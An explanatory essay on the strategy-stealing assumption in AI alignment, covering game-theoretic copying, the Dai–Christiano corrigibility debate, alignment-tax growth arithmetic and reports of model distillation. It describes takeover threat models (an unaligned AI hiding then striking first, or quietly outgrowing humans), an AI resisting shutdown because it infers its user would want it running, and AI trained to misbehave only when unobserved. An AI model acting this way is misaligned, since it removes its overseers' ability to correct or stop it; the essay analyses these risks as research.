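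A more careful copier can avoid losing heavily even at rock-paper-scissors. Feldman, Kalai and Tennenholtz devised a method called copycat for a player who sees the opponent's moves but never learns who won, against an opponent who knows the whole game. *Winning Without Observing Payoffs* (2024) explains that the copier keeps the record balanced. If the copier has often played rock against paper, it tries to play paper against rock about as often. In a symmetric game where one player's gain is the other's loss, the results of these two kinds of round cancel out.

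Copycat's average loss per round is at most *n*/√(2*T*) times the largest amount at stake in a round, where *n* is the number of possible moves and *T* is the number of rounds. For rock-paper-scissors with a stake of 1, this limit is about 0.21 after a hundred rounds and 0.02 after ten thousand. After one round it is about 2.1, which guarantees nothing because a player can lose at most 1. The method therefore gives a strong guarantee to a copier who can withstand many small losses, but none in a struggle that a single move could decide.

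### When the players' situations differ

In all of these results, an action is the same choice for whoever takes it. But buying the nearest port is a different choice for a company on the coast than for one in the mountains. To allow for such differences, Taylor suggested treating an action as a method for turning an agent's situation into a strategy for gaining resources. Copying then means applying the same method to different circumstances. She left open how to work out the method from another agent's behaviour.

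Even if somebody worked out the method, the theorem would apply only if the method were equally effective for everyone. Both companies can follow the method "buy the nearest port", but it is worth much more to one of them. Describing actions in general terms therefore doesn't remove the need for equal positions.

*Unbeatable imitation of a friend* (2025) gives a small formal example of this. Two pairs of players play separate rounds of the same game, and a player in one pair copies the player in the same role in the other. In one case, the copier makes the same move as the player it copies in every round but always earns less, because its opponent behaves differently. The paper also identifies exactly the games in which this cannot happen.

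Positions can also change as a contest goes on. Ablin and Cohen (2025), in *Playing Markov Games Without Observing Payoffs*, extended the copycat method to games in which each round's moves affect what the next round's moves are worth. The copier doesn't need to know the payoffs or how moves change the state of play, but in every state, swapping the two players' moves must swap their payoffs. Ablin and Cohen also proved that games that are symmetric only as a whole can be converted into this form without changing either side's expected payoff.

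This condition rules out a lasting advantage, because if every state is symmetric, each player can expect at least to break even from that point on. Contests for resources rarely meet this condition. A company that makes money early can buy factories and make more money later, and a rival who copies it a year behind may find the best sites taken. Ablin and Cohen also have results for games that are only approximately symmetric, but a growing lead takes a contest further from symmetry with every round.

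An explainer on strategy-stealing, written under the mentorship of the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, concluded that Taylor's theorems don't give Christiano's model much support. It objected that the first theorem covers only a particular type of game, and that the second requires a coalition of a certain size and prior knowledge of the other players' strategies. The objections about the first theorem and coalition size do little to weaken Christiano's argument, since he relied on the second theorem and a 99-to-1 majority is easily large enough for it. The need to know the other players' strategies is a more serious problem. So is the theorem's assumption that an AI and a group of people with the same resources are interchangeable, because that is most of what Christiano needed to show.

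## Can a strategy be matched without seeing or understanding it?

In Taylor's theorem, a majority can learn the minority's policy before choosing its own. But people might never find out what an unaligned AI is planning, and might not understand the plan if they did. How much this matters depends on what copying a strategy involves.

Suppose a company opens a shop in a town whose growth nobody else has noticed. A rival that imitates what it sees will open a shop across the road a year later. A rival that runs the same search, using the same population figures, may pick that town or one just as good without hearing of the first company's plans. A third rival never looks at the figures, so it misses an equally good town that it could have chosen.

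The argument from Hex shows only that a good enough strategy exists, not how to find it. Christiano's argument requires more, because people's AI systems would have to find such a strategy and use it in time.

### When imitation comes too late

A commenter on Christiano's essay mocked imitation with a story about a duel between two cowboys. Slow-Finger Bob expects to hold his own by copying Fast-twitch Fred, but Fred shoots him, and Bob realizes only as he dies that the strategy to copy was to shoot first. The commenter conceded that a slower man doesn't really have half the power in a duel, and so gave both men the same reaction speed. Bob still loses, because he can't copy the first shot until Fred has fired it.

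The commenter's other example was a weak player who mirrors a stronger opponent's moves in a game like Gomoku, where whoever gets five stones in a row first wins. The mirroring player is always one stone short when the opponent finishes a row. Computer analysis has shown that the player who moves first in Gomoku can always win, so the second player has no equally good strategy, copied or not.

Another reader replied that Christiano's assumption is about which strategies are available, not about repeating an opponent's moves.

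Another kind of duel shows how a player can have an equally good strategy without seeing any of the opponent's play. *Silent Duels and an Old Paper of Restrepo* (Kun, 2018) describes a version in which two men run at each other with pistols, and the chance of a hit rises from zero at the start to certainty when they meet. Waiting improves a man's aim but gives his opponent more time to fire. The duel is "silent" because neither man can tell whether the other has already fired and missed. *Silent Duels Parsing the Construction* (Kun, 2019) explains that a game like this is fair if both players have the same actions and payoffs, so each can be sure of at least breaking even on average.

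Let *t* run from 0 at the start of the duel to 1 when the two men meet. If each man has one bullet and the chance of a hit rises evenly, the best plan is to hold fire until *t* = 1/3 and then fire at a random moment, with probability density 1/(4*t*³). A duellist who follows this plan fires before the halfway point five times out of eight. He can work the plan out before the duel, and no opponent can do better than break even against it.

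But both men know they are in a duel. If one didn't know, the other could wait to fire until he couldn't miss.

The commenter similarly replied that an unaligned AI might hide from the people who control 99% of the world's resources and then wipe them out with a single strike they couldn't block. People's counterpart to this strategy is to destroy the AI with overwhelming force, but they can't do that if they don't know it exists. The commenter thought that a group with even 0.25% of the world's resources would have a high chance of winning, because attack is currently so much easier than defence, but gave no calculation. When a reader pointed out that Christiano had discussed related dangers, the commenter answered that Christiano should have qualified his opening claim, since the reasoning about 99% and 1% applies only if neither side can eliminate the other.

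Suppose that whoever strikes first gets everything, and that each of Christiano's hundred groups, 99 of them human, is equally likely to be first. The expected share of humans as a whole is then still 99%. But this works only if all 99 human groups are secretly preparing to destroy everyone else, which hardly anybody would want, even as a way of beating an AI. People could instead prepare defences before they know who might attack them. These defences wouldn't have to resemble the attacker's plan, but people would need enough resources to build them, and defence may take more resources than attack even if the groups are evenly matched.

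### Searching for a plan without a fixed goal

Wei Dai raised a less violent possibility, which he called "cryptic strategies". An unaligned AI might follow a long-term plan that neither people nor an AI working for them could observe or understand. Christiano answered that the aligned AI could still use the procedure that had produced the plan.

Dai asked how a corrigible AI, meaning one that leaves people able to correct it and stay in control, could match the strategy of an AI that wants paperclips. The paperclip AI can rank plans by how many paperclips they lead to. The corrigible AI has no such goal of its own. It serves people who don't yet know what they want in the long run, so it can't run exactly the same procedure.

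Christiano said that the aligned AI would look for a plan that was good for its user. He argued that even if it understood nothing about the user, it should do no worse than an AI that looked for a plan useful to many different long-term goals. It could learn and use the same facts about gaining influence that the unaligned AI might discover. One natural plan would be to get into a strong position and later ask the user what to do with it.

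This puzzled Dai, because Christiano had warned elsewhere against an AI that works out what its user values and then which behaviour would best serve those values. Such an AI could escape its user's control by accident, after a series of innocent steps. Christiano explained that he meant only that the AI would gather the kinds of resources the user thinks are valuable, without causing harm the user would consider serious.

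Dai then asked what would happen if the user failed to realise the value of some resource, such as a strategic location, a reputation, or a technology that takes a long time to develop. If the AI relies on its user to decide what is worth having, the user does the long-term planning and must compete with unaligned AI systems that are far better at it than any human.

Christiano thinks the user doesn't need to know why a resource matters. If the user expects the resources other agents are gathering to be more useful than those the user's AI is gathering, the AI would do better, by the user's own standards, to gather what the others do.

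Dai replied with an example from chess. Someone playing against a superhuman AI can know that it is getting better positions and still not know how to respond. The player's only remedy is to let their own AI make every decision, and that AI must aim directly at winning rather than at whatever the player thinks would help.

The example is a good answer to the claim that a general argument about resources is enough, because people can know they are falling behind without knowing how to catch up. But a chess player who hands over every move gives up very little, since the player and the AI agree on what counts as winning. People who don't yet know what they want can't give their AI a goal as clear as checkmate. If it made every decision for them, it might gain a lot of influence in a form they couldn't use or take back.

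A player who hands over every move can also still stop the game. Christiano seems to have had something like this in mind when he later explained what he meant by serving people's short-term preferences. He was thinking of an instruction to make money and keep the user in control of the resulting company and its profits, or simply to acquire flexible influence for the user, rather than an instruction to start a car company. The user would decide the purpose of the business and leave the business decisions to the AI.

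### Plans that people can evaluate but not understand

Dai objected that Christiano had earlier described much narrower preferences, such as a user's wish to schedule an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, which an AI would learn. Dai suspected that Christiano was using "short-term preferences" vaguely, relying on narrow ones when he argued that an AI would be safe and on much broader ones when he argued that it could compete.

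Christiano answered that the narrow designs were meant for one step in a longer training process and weren't supposed to be more capable than their overseers. He said the AI that people actually used would learn from an even smarter AI, whose estimates of what resources are worth would reflect everything unaligned AI systems had learned about it.

People would then have to decide whether to trust plans they might not understand. In one of Christiano's examples, an AI proposes a design for a particle accelerator and gives a reason nobody can make sense of. People can approve the design and see what happens, or refuse and permanently give up many things their AI could do for them.

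Dai distinguished plans that people can understand from plans that they can only evaluate. People understand a plan if they can grasp the reasons for it themselves, perhaps after AI assistants have answered questions or given lectures. To evaluate a plan, they only need to take part in a procedure that scores it. For instance, a person might ask one assistant to check each step of the physics behind an accelerator and another to look for flaws, then approve the accelerator based on their reports without knowing why it should work.

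An AI limited to plans that people can understand can't match a strategy beyond human understanding, and an unaligned AI has no reason to accept that limit. Dai therefore guessed that Christiano had evaluation in mind, at least when arguing that a corrigible AI could compete. Christiano didn't use the distinction himself. He cared about what people would prefer on reflection, and treated the judgement of people with AI help as one possible way to find that out. He had good reason to bring in reflection, because users may be unable to tell whether they are still in control, and an AI that keeps them in control has to do more than make them feel that they are.

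Somebody has to work out what people would prefer on reflection, and if the AI does this, people's control depends on its judgement. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, had defined a corrigible AI as one that cooperates when its creators try to correct it, even though most goals would give it a reason to resist. Dai pointed out that an AI might conclude, rightly or wrongly, that its user would on reflection want it to keep running. It could then resist the user's actual attempt to switch it off.

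Christiano agreed that following people's considered preferences isn't the same as being corrigible. He thought people might want to enforce corrigibility in every case as a safeguard, even where they wouldn't choose it on reflection. He also expected that if a well-calibrated AI with a good enough understanding of humans decided not to be corrigible, it would be right on average. Dai answered that the AI would first have to learn the correct way to reflect and start from an accurate picture of the right person's mind, and neither seemed obviously easy to him. Christiano accepted that the AI must still be trying to do the right thing, and said the main way to fail seemed to be ending up with an AI that wasn't.

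The safeguard has a drawback in a contest, because an AI that always defers to its user will also carry out the user's mistakes, which Dai expected unaligned AI systems to exploit. An AI that overrules its user's mistakes could do better, but the user would have no way to stop it when the AI was the one that was wrong. Dai called this a fundamental tension between corrigibility and long-term success, and thought it lay behind many of the failures on Christiano's list.

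### An AI with only instrumental goals

One way to avoid choosing which long-term goal a corrigible AI should plan for could be to build an AI that has none. *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) begins with someone who wants only to bake a chocolate cake. This person doesn't mind if the oven melts ten minutes after the cake is done. But they can't wreck the oven or break the eggs while getting cocoa powder, because the cake depends on both. Buying cocoa is an instrumental goal, so it comes with limits that the terminal goal lacks.

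A restaurant chef who cares only about the restaurant's success doesn't know what customers will order tomorrow and shares the kitchen with other chefs, so it makes sense to keep counters clear and put the eggs where others will look for them. Wentworth and Lorell suggest building an AI whose highest goals are all of this kind. It would stay out of the way of the subgoals that most agents share, make useful resources available to others, and behave predictably. They think such an AI would be corrigible towards people in general, whatever those people wanted.

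The proposal resembles Christiano's search for plans that serve many long-term goals, but it doesn't settle who benefits. The chefs cooperate because they all want the same restaurant to succeed. One commenter predicted that an AI with only instrumental goals would turn the universe into batteries, computers and robots, and asked whether he would be allowed to spend the money in its pocket. The reply was that the AI would build such things only where they didn't interfere with other agents' plans, and would leave them easy for others to use. Another commenter observed that a chef's limits do little to keep the kitchen liveable for cockroaches.

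An AI that served only widely shared subgoals would have a serious weakness in a contest with an unaligned AI. The unaligned AI also wants energy and computers, so the first AI would have no reason to favour people over it. Designers could tell the first AI to work for particular people, but it would then need some way to judge what was good for them, which raises Dai's questions again.

Commenters also doubted that the limits would hold in a conflict. In war or law enforcement, each side is trying to spoil the other's plans, so it has little reason to keep shared resources usable for its opponent. If one agent became powerful enough to ignore all the others, their goals would no longer limit what it did. Wentworth and Lorell offer the idea as a starting point for research and leave the exact form of the limits to later work. Their idea may describe a considerate AI in a mostly cooperative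 world, but it doesn't explain how such an AI would match a ruthless one.

### What Dai and Christiano left unresolved

Dai had asked for a description of what people and their AI would do when they matched a strategy, and how this would keep people in control without making them fall behind. He thought it was unjustified to treat successful matching as the default until somebody provided one. Christiano didn't provide one. He said he had little time to continue and expected the big problems in his approach to lie elsewhere. His answers show that an AI can look for useful resources without a fixed goal of its own, but not that people could check its plans well enough or fast enough to keep up with an AI that nobody checks.

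The outcome depends heavily on whether checking causes a single delay or slows growth permanently. Suppose an unaligned AI starts with 1% of all resources and grows by 10% a year, while people and their AI systems hold the rest and grow by 9% because they evaluate each plan before acting on it. The unaligned AI would have about 2.5% of the total after a hundred years and nearly half after five hundred.

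## What happens to copying when AI systems cannot be aligned?

Christiano's greatest worry about his assumption is that people might be unable to build an AI that even tries to work for them. Suppose that every AI above a certain level of ability wants to fill the universe with paperclips, whoever builds it and whatever they intended. Building one is then a good strategy for someone who wants paperclips. People who want anything else can follow the same steps, but they will get paperclips too.

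Failing to align AI does so much damage because it takes away the AI that was supposed to copy other agents' strategies. If nobody can build an aligned AI, people have to compete using their own labour or AI systems weak enough for them to control.

Christiano doubts that this would be enough. In an interview with Filan (2021), he described a world where machines do almost all the important thinking and outnumber people ten to one. If AI is by far the most efficient way to get things done, people who distrust it have nobody else to give the work to, and getting everyone to stop using it might be very hard. People may also find out too late that they want to take the work back, when the AI systems may already control whatever they would have used to do so.

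He didn't think this was bound to happen. He guessed that the risk of failing to align AI makes the future 10% or 20% worse on average, and that the loss would be close to 100% if the worst possible failure were certain.

### Two companies that can copy each other

Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, start with equal resources and build equally capable AI systems, and each can copy what the other builds. What Birch gains by copying depends on who knows how to align AI.

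| Who can align AI | What Birch gains by copying Alder's AI | Who ends up with the influence |
|---|---|---|
| Neither company | A capable AI that doesn't work for Birch | The AI systems |
| Only Alder | The same, unless Birch also gets Alder's alignment method or a finished system that will work for Birch | Alder and Birch's AI |
| Both, at a cost | An AI that works for Birch, if Birch pays the cost | Alder and Birch, though an unaligned AI may outgrow them |
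| Both, at no cost | A capable AI that works for Birch | Alder and Birch, in proportion to what they started with |

If neither company can align AI, copying may still look profitable for years, because an AI that wants paperclips has reason to earn money and please its owner while it depends on them. But in the long run, neither company keeps any influence. If Alder's AI wants paperclips and Birch's wants staples, the two systems may be able to match each other's strategies, so something like Christiano's assumption could hold between them but fail for everybody else. A company that understood it would lose its influence either way would have no reason to rush to beat its rival. Companies might race anyway, because they misjudge what they have built or care mostly about the next few years' profits.

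If only Alder can align AI, whether Birch can get an aligned AI by copying depends on what it copies. If Birch got hold of a finished system that works for whoever operates it, Birch would have an aligned AI without knowing how to make one. A system that works only for Alder would be of no use to Birch. If Birch instead trains its own system to perform as well as Alder's, it may reproduce the abilities of Alder's system but not its aims.

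Alder then shares the future with Birch's AI rather than with Birch. Alder still gets half, but Alder's owners probably have more in common with Birch's owners than with an AI that wants paperclips. So if Birch is going to build a powerful AI anyway, Alder has a good reason to give away its alignment method, even if it keeps everything else secret.

When alignment takes resources, each company is tempted to skip it. A company that skips alignment has a stronger AI straight away and learns only later that the AI isn't working for it. Alder may also skip alignment because it expects Birch to, and Birch may reason the same way about Alder.

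Christiano's argument works as he intended only if aligning an AI puts its developer at no disadvantage. In that case, an unaligned AI built by accident starts with a small share of resources and can't outgrow everyone else merely because it is unaligned. Real companies might fall between this case and the one where alignment is impossible, for instance if they could align AI with goals that are easy to measure but not with others.

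### A cost paid once and a cost paid every year

The alignment tax is the extra money or time needed, or the performance lost, to make an AI aligned rather than merely capable. An aligned AI might be slower because it acts cautiously or waits for a person's approval, or its developer might have to spend longer testing it. An AI that refuses to lie may also be at a disadvantage, but that comes from the values people want it to have, not from the difficulty of giving it those values. One can think of a complete failure to align AI as the extreme case, in which alignment would take more money, time or lost performance than anyone could manage.

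*A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing*, an essay on Christiano's assumption, explains why it matters whether the tax affects growth. It compares handing power to an unaligned AI with putting money into a Ponzi scheme and never getting it back. Someone who loses half their savings this way still has the other half. But if a competing investment firm ends up with the lost half and triples its money every year while the victim only doubles theirs, after ten years the firm has about 98% of their combined wealth. People would therefore have to make two mistakes to lose almost everything, first handing over some power that they can't take back and then letting the AI's power grow faster than their own.

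The following figures are illustrative, since nobody knows how large the alignment tax would be. The aligned side starts with 99 units of resources and the unaligned side with 1. If alignment uses up 10% of the aligned side's resources once, that side has 89.1 units left, or about 98.9% of the new total. If both sides then grow at the same rate, their shares stay the same.

If alignment slows growth, the aligned side eventually loses any lead. Suppose the unaligned side doubles its resources every *u* years and the aligned side every *a* years, where *a* is longer than *u*. The aligned side starts out 99 times as large, so the unaligned side needs about 6.63 more doublings than the aligned side to catch up. It gains 1/*u* − 1/*a* doublings on the aligned side each year, so the two are equal after about 6.63 ÷ (1/*u* − 1/*a*) years. The table gives the results when the unaligned side doubles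 every year.

| Aligned side doubles every | Aligned share after 10 years | Years until the sides are equal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 99% | Never |
| 1.1 years | 98.1% | 73 |
| 1.25 years | 96.1% | 33 |
| 1.5 years | 90.8% | 20 |
| 2 years | 75.6% | 13 |

Doubling every year is far faster than any economy grows today, but Christiano gave Filan a reason to take it seriously. He said the cost of getting the same work out of an AI system tends to halve in roughly a year. This matters little while AI does only a small part of the world's work. Once AI systems can replace workers and researchers, doubling their number is more like doubling the number of people, although he expects bottlenecks to keep output from doubling quite as fast.

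Growth like this can't go on for long, which helps the aligned side if the tax is small. Energy is a rough measure of resources. People use about 20 terawatts, and the Sun gives off about 20 trillion times as much. If the unaligned side doubles every year and the aligned side every 1.1 years, together they will need the Sun's entire output after about 48 years, when the aligned side will still have a little over 80% of the total. Unless both sides can keep growing at that rate beyond the solar system, the unaligned side can catch up only by taking resources from the aligned side.

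When the tax is large, the unaligned side catches up before physical limits can stop it. If the aligned side's resources double only every two years, the sides are equal after 13 years, when their combined resources have grown only about 200-fold. The limit would have to be much lower to preserve the aligned side's lead. A shortage of sites, materials or customers could impose such a limit, but it would have to do so within the first few years to keep the aligned side's share close to 99%.

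The calculation also holds only if the aligned side does nothing except grow. Christiano pointed out that a side with 99% of all resources could regulate the other side, tax it or shut it down. If the aligned side took 10% longer to double its resources, people would have decades to notice that their share was falling. If it took twice as long, their share would fall by nearly 25 percentage points in the first ten years, and the unaligned side would be much harder to stop by then.

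Technical research on alignment could also lower the tax. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* describes this research as an attempt to make aligned AI about as profitable as unaligned AI, and compares it with making it cheaper not to emit greenhouse gases. The essay argues that most people would choose aligned AI if it cost them little, because they don't want humanity to go extinct. Some people would still choose unaligned AI, but they wouldn't have an advantage over everyone else.

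### How people would come to hold 99%

In all these examples, the aligned side has a huge lead. Such a lead puzzled Rohin Shah, because he expected unaligned AI to get most of the resources if people failed at alignment. He could think of one kind of world where people might hold 99% of resources. In that world, many groups would have powerful AI, its abilities would have improved gradually, and people would have mostly solved alignment. Somebody could still create an unaligned AI by accident or out of malice, but it would be a small part of a world that already contained many aligned ones.

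Shah's doubt doesn't change the arithmetic, but it greatly limits when the arithmetic applies. People can't count on starting with 99% while they work out how to align AI, because they would probably have that share only if they had already succeeded. If each side starts with half, and the unaligned side doubles its resources every year while the aligned side takes two years, the aligned side has about 3% of the total after ten years. If it had started with 99%, it would have had about 76%.

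People could also lose a lead by giving away their resources. Wei Dai worried that people who care too little about the long run would lose out to AI systems that care about nothing else. Christiano replied that he was particularly concerned about people handing their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time. He thought this was worse than those people dropping out of the competition, since it gives the unaligned side a larger share, and that it probably belonged on his list of failures. It could happen even if some people understood alignment well, because many others might be busy with something else.

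Losing a small fraction of resources every year has much the same effect as growing slightly more slowly. Suppose people and unaligned systems grow their resources at the same rate, but each year people hand 1% of what they hold to the unaligned systems and never get it back. People's share of the total falls from 99% to half in 68 years, even if they never lose a fight or make one very bad decision.

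The loss might not show up in anybody's accounts. Christiano asked Filan to imagine somebody who is very rich on paper but whose instructions to subordinates never have any effect. This person can't find out what is happening or whom to hold responsible. If alignment fails, Christiano expects this kind of drift to be more likely than a war between humanity and machines, because he doesn't expect people to push back very hard. People could therefore own 99% of the world's companies while having much less than 99% of the influence.

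Copying could also make many AI systems fail at the same time. In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, a talk to other researchers, Christiano discussed why such failures might happen. Suppose 99 human groups each have an AI, and any design has a 10% chance of a hidden flaw that makes the AI unaligned. If every group has its own design, about ten groups on average lose control of their AI and the other 89 keep it. If all the groups have copied one design, there is a 90% chance that they all keep control and a 10% chance that they all lose it. The average number of failures is the same, but if the shared design is flawed, no group is left to help.

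Christiano expects AI systems to do most of the work of monitoring other AI systems, because events will be too fast and complicated for people to follow. In his hopeful scenarios, good AI keeps bad AI in check. This works only if the monitors don't share the flaw they are looking for. Groups that copy the best available AI gain ability, but they may lose the protection of having different systems.

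### How quickly rivals catch up

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that within months, rivals can reproduce much of what a leading AI can do. The best measurements compare closed models, which people can use only through their developer, with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, Edwards and Emberson (2026) made this comparison for the research organisation Epoch AI, using an index that combines many tests of ability. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, they took the best open model and looked for the last date when the leading model at the time was not significantly better.

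Open models lagged by four months on average, or six if catching up means getting a strictly higher score. On a typical day the leading model was 8 points ahead, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found an average lag of three months between January 2023 and October 2025, so the lag has grown slightly. The true gap may be larger, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and companies don't always release their most capable models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly in which open models were about seven months behind.

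The UK government's AI Security Institute found that open models' lag behind the frontier is shrinking in cybersecurity. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2, an open model released in June 2026, did about as well on 70 short tasks as the best models from four months earlier. In a longer simulated exercise, it got as far as a model released almost seven months before it. Through most of 2025, open models had lagged by six to ten months. On the short tasks that GLM-5.2 and the older Claude Opus 4.6 both solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost about $6 a task, compared with $15 for Opus 4.6.

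AISI warned that these results don't show whether open models will match the unusually large advances that two closed models made in April 2026. A later test gives some reason to doubt that they will. The news site The Decoder reports that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, beat GLM-5.2 on cybersecurity tasks but was still far behind the leading American models.

None of this proves copying, since a company can catch up through its own research. But leading developers say that some rivals do copy, through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax alone accounted for over 13 million of these exchanges,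 and OpenAI and Google published similar evidence at about the same time (Wildeford, *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models*). In June, Anthropic made a similar accusation against operators linked to Alibaba (Ofonagoro, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*, 2026).

Most recently, OpenAI said on 30 September 2026 that it had disrupted a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning, and it linked a core group of the accounts involved to Moonshot. International Business Times UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026) cites anonymous sources who claim that DeepSeek and Moonshot relied heavily on the outputs of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model, to train their latest systems. The article stresses that nobody has published logs or training data that would confirm this, and Moonshot has previously denied developing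 its models through distillation. China has publicly rejected the accusations, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

The accusers compete with the accused, so their claims about how much distillation contributed deserve some caution. But companies on both sides seem to find distillation useful. Tom's Hardware cites a newspaper report that Thinking Machines, an American company, used a Moonshot model to generate some of its early training data.

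Developers can make distillation harder. International Business Times UK reports Anthropic's claim that new safeguards have cut the data harvested from its models by 90% to 99%. The same article says the restrictions may have pushed the companies harvesting the data towards OpenAI. Tom's Hardware says buyers can also get records of other people's conversations with a model, which are much harder to control. One company's defences may therefore do little to slow the spread of capability if its competitors' models are nearly as good.

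This is literal copying, which Christiano didn't have in mind, and it works despite the delay. A steady delay of a few months lowers the aligned side's share only once. If resources double every year and the aligned side is always four months behind, its share falls from 99% to about 98.7%. If growth sped up so that resources doubled every month, the same delay would reduce its share to 86%.

### Whether the aims spread with the ability

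People trying to match an unaligned AI benefit from the spread of ability only if they can direct what they have copied. Anthropic says that models built through illicit distillation are unlikely to keep the originals' safeguards. It has a commercial reason to say so, but government tests suggest the same. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from helping with cyberattacks. AISI found that safeguards barely hindered its own tests of open models, and notes that people with a model's parameters can often remove its training to refuse harmful requests.

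However, an AI without safeguards may still be aligned with its user. If it helps with anything at all, it may be doing exactly what that user wants, even if that makes it dangerous to everyone else. So these findings show that a developer's limits are often lost in copying, but not that the copies have aims of their own.

The tests suggest that rivals can copy a good deal of obedience along with ability. GLM-5.2 took many steps towards a goal set by its testers, which is evidence that several developers can direct their systems on tasks with a clear measure of success. It is weaker evidence of what such a system would do with large amounts of money or power, because an AI with aims different from its developer's might also do well in a test.

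Suppose a developer's tests show that a new model doesn't reliably keep to what the developer has authorised, and the developer decides not to release it. The developer has built a capable system that it can't direct well enough to use. But it has detected the problem and can still hold the model back, which would be impossible in the worst cases Christiano describes.

Fixing such a problem may be harder than finding it. Christiano says that if people penalise an AI whenever they catch it misbehaving, training could produce an AI that behaves well or one that misbehaves only when nobody will find out. Both would avoid the penalty, and he thinks it is unclear which would result. A model that fails a test and later passes it may therefore be safer, or only better at passing the test. But he expects that if these dangers are real, experiments will probably give clear evidence of them in advance.

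Holding back a model is also an alignment tax, and its size depends on whether the developer can make one model safe while building the next. Suppose each generation of AI takes a year to build, doubles its owner's resources and needs another three months of work to make it safe. If the developer can do the safety work while building the next generation, it stays three months behind and its share hardly changes. If it has to make each model safe before using it to build the next, it doubles its resources only every 1.25 years, and the unaligned side catches up in 33 years instead of never.

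The speed at which capability spreads also limits how long a careful developer can wait. If less careful rivals are four to seven months behind, the leading developer has about that long to make a model safe before somebody else has an equally capable one. A developer that needs a year has to accept falling behind, persuade its rivals to wait too, or help them align their systems.

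## Can AI systems be pointed at every goal equally well?

An AI that tries to do whatever its owner asks may still be much better at fulfilling some requests than others. The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger thinks of strategy-stealing mainly as the question of whether a single AI system, or a single method of training one, is equally good at pursuing all the goals that people might give it. Christiano instead compared people with an unaligned rival.

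If AI systems serve some goals better than others, this could matter even if nobody ever built an unaligned AI. Hubinger expects most early powerful systems to be much alike, because copying a design is easier than inventing one. If everybody uses copies of an AI with the same bias, people who hold the better-served goals will gain an advantage over everyone else. When one person holds several goals, the better-served ones may crowd out the rest.

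### How a measurable goal could take over

Hubinger imagines an AI that tries to do whatever Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, tells it to. Pichai wants Google to make money, but presumably he also wants his family to be safe and the world to be in good shape. If the AI is much better at making money than at improving the world, he might give it a lot of power to make money without realising that his other aims will lose out. Or he might see the danger but have little choice, because competing companies are using similar systems.

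Pichai's other aims could lose out to profit even though money is the standard example of flexible influence. He could let the AI make money now and spend it on those aims later, but this works only if he eventually finds a way to turn money into what he wants. If his AI stays bad at that, he could keep all the money and still not achieve his other aims.

Dividing resources between the two kinds of aim also puts an agent at a competitive disadvantage. A company that spends half its profits on public wellbeing will fall further and further behind a rival that reinvests everything, as will a company that pays an alignment tax every year.

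Rohin Shah asked why people couldn't just tell an AI not to push too hard on the aims it understands until it has worked out the others. That might be enough for an owner without rivals, but Pichai would also need his competitors to hold back, or he would have to accept falling behind them.

Christiano's list of failures includes a similar problem with institutions, which can pursue agendas of their own. If large groups of people are much more effective when they work towards something measurable, society might end up pursuing what he calls generalisations of short-term metrics. He says "generalisations" because he expects a purely short-term focus to correct itself over the very long run. For example, a company that ruins next year's profits to improve this year's will tend to lose to one that plans ahead, but the winner may still care only about profit.

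He was less worried about institutions than about AI, partly because he thought institutions were much weaker than people in the relevant sense and would probably remain so for some time. This would be less reassuring if AI were good mainly at measurable goals, because it would strengthen the institutions that pursue such goals but do little for other institutions.

Institutions have had this trouble without AI. Manheim (2023), in *Building less-flawed metrics*, warns that naive use of metrics can distort an organisation and even undermine its original goal. Chaigneau, Edmans and Sahuguet (2026), in *The Value of Non-Value-Maximizing Managers*, show that when profit is easier to measure than social impact, a company that wants both may do better to appoint a manager biased towards impact than to follow the usual advice and appoint one who balances the two as investors would. The company can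 then reward profit strongly without drawing too many resources away from impact.

A developer could try to give an AI a similar bias. But a company can look for a manager who already cares about impact, whereas the developer would have to train the AI to care about something the developer can't measure well.

### Optimisation power in bits

Measuring how uneven an AI is requires a way to compare its success at different goals. Hubinger adapted a measure from *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of MIRI's founders. Yudkowsky ranks all possible outcomes by how much an agent prefers them, then calculates what fraction are at least as good as the one the agent achieved. If the fraction is one in a million, the agent's optimisation power is the base-2 logarithm of a million, or about 20 bits. Each additional bit means the fraction is half as large.

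Hubinger applies this to actions. Suppose a company has 1,024 possible plans, and an AI picks the eighth best for revenue. Eight of the 1,024 plans, or one in 128, are at least that good, so the choice shows 7 bits of optimisation power.

That figure describes one choice, but a system makes many choices of varying quality. To score the whole system, Hubinger compares it with a quantilizer, an agent that ranks the possible actions and picks at random from the top fraction *q*, so it does better when *q* is smaller. With a *q* of 0.1, it picks from the best 10%, which is roughly like drawing ten actions at random and keeping the best one.

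The system's score comes from the quantilizer that does exactly as well as the system. More precisely, *q*\* is the smallest *q* whose quantilizer does no better than the system, and the system's optimisation power is −log₂ *q*\*. (Hubinger's own wording asks for the smallest *q* whose quantilizer is at least as good as the system. Taken literally, that has no answer, because every smaller *q* would also qualify.)

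Suppose the AI always finds the best of the 1,024 plans when the company asks for revenue. Then *q*\* is 1/1024 and the AI has 10 bits of optimisation power. But when the company asks for public wellbeing, the AI's plans are on average as good as a random pick from the best 128. Then *q*\* is 1/8 and the AI has 3 bits.

Hubinger calls a system or training method compatible with strategy-stealing if its optimisation power varies little, as measured by standard deviation, across the goals people might want it to pursue. In this example, both figures are 3.5 bits from the average of 6.5, so the standard deviation is 3.5 bits. An AI that was equally good at pursuing both goals would have a standard deviation of zero.

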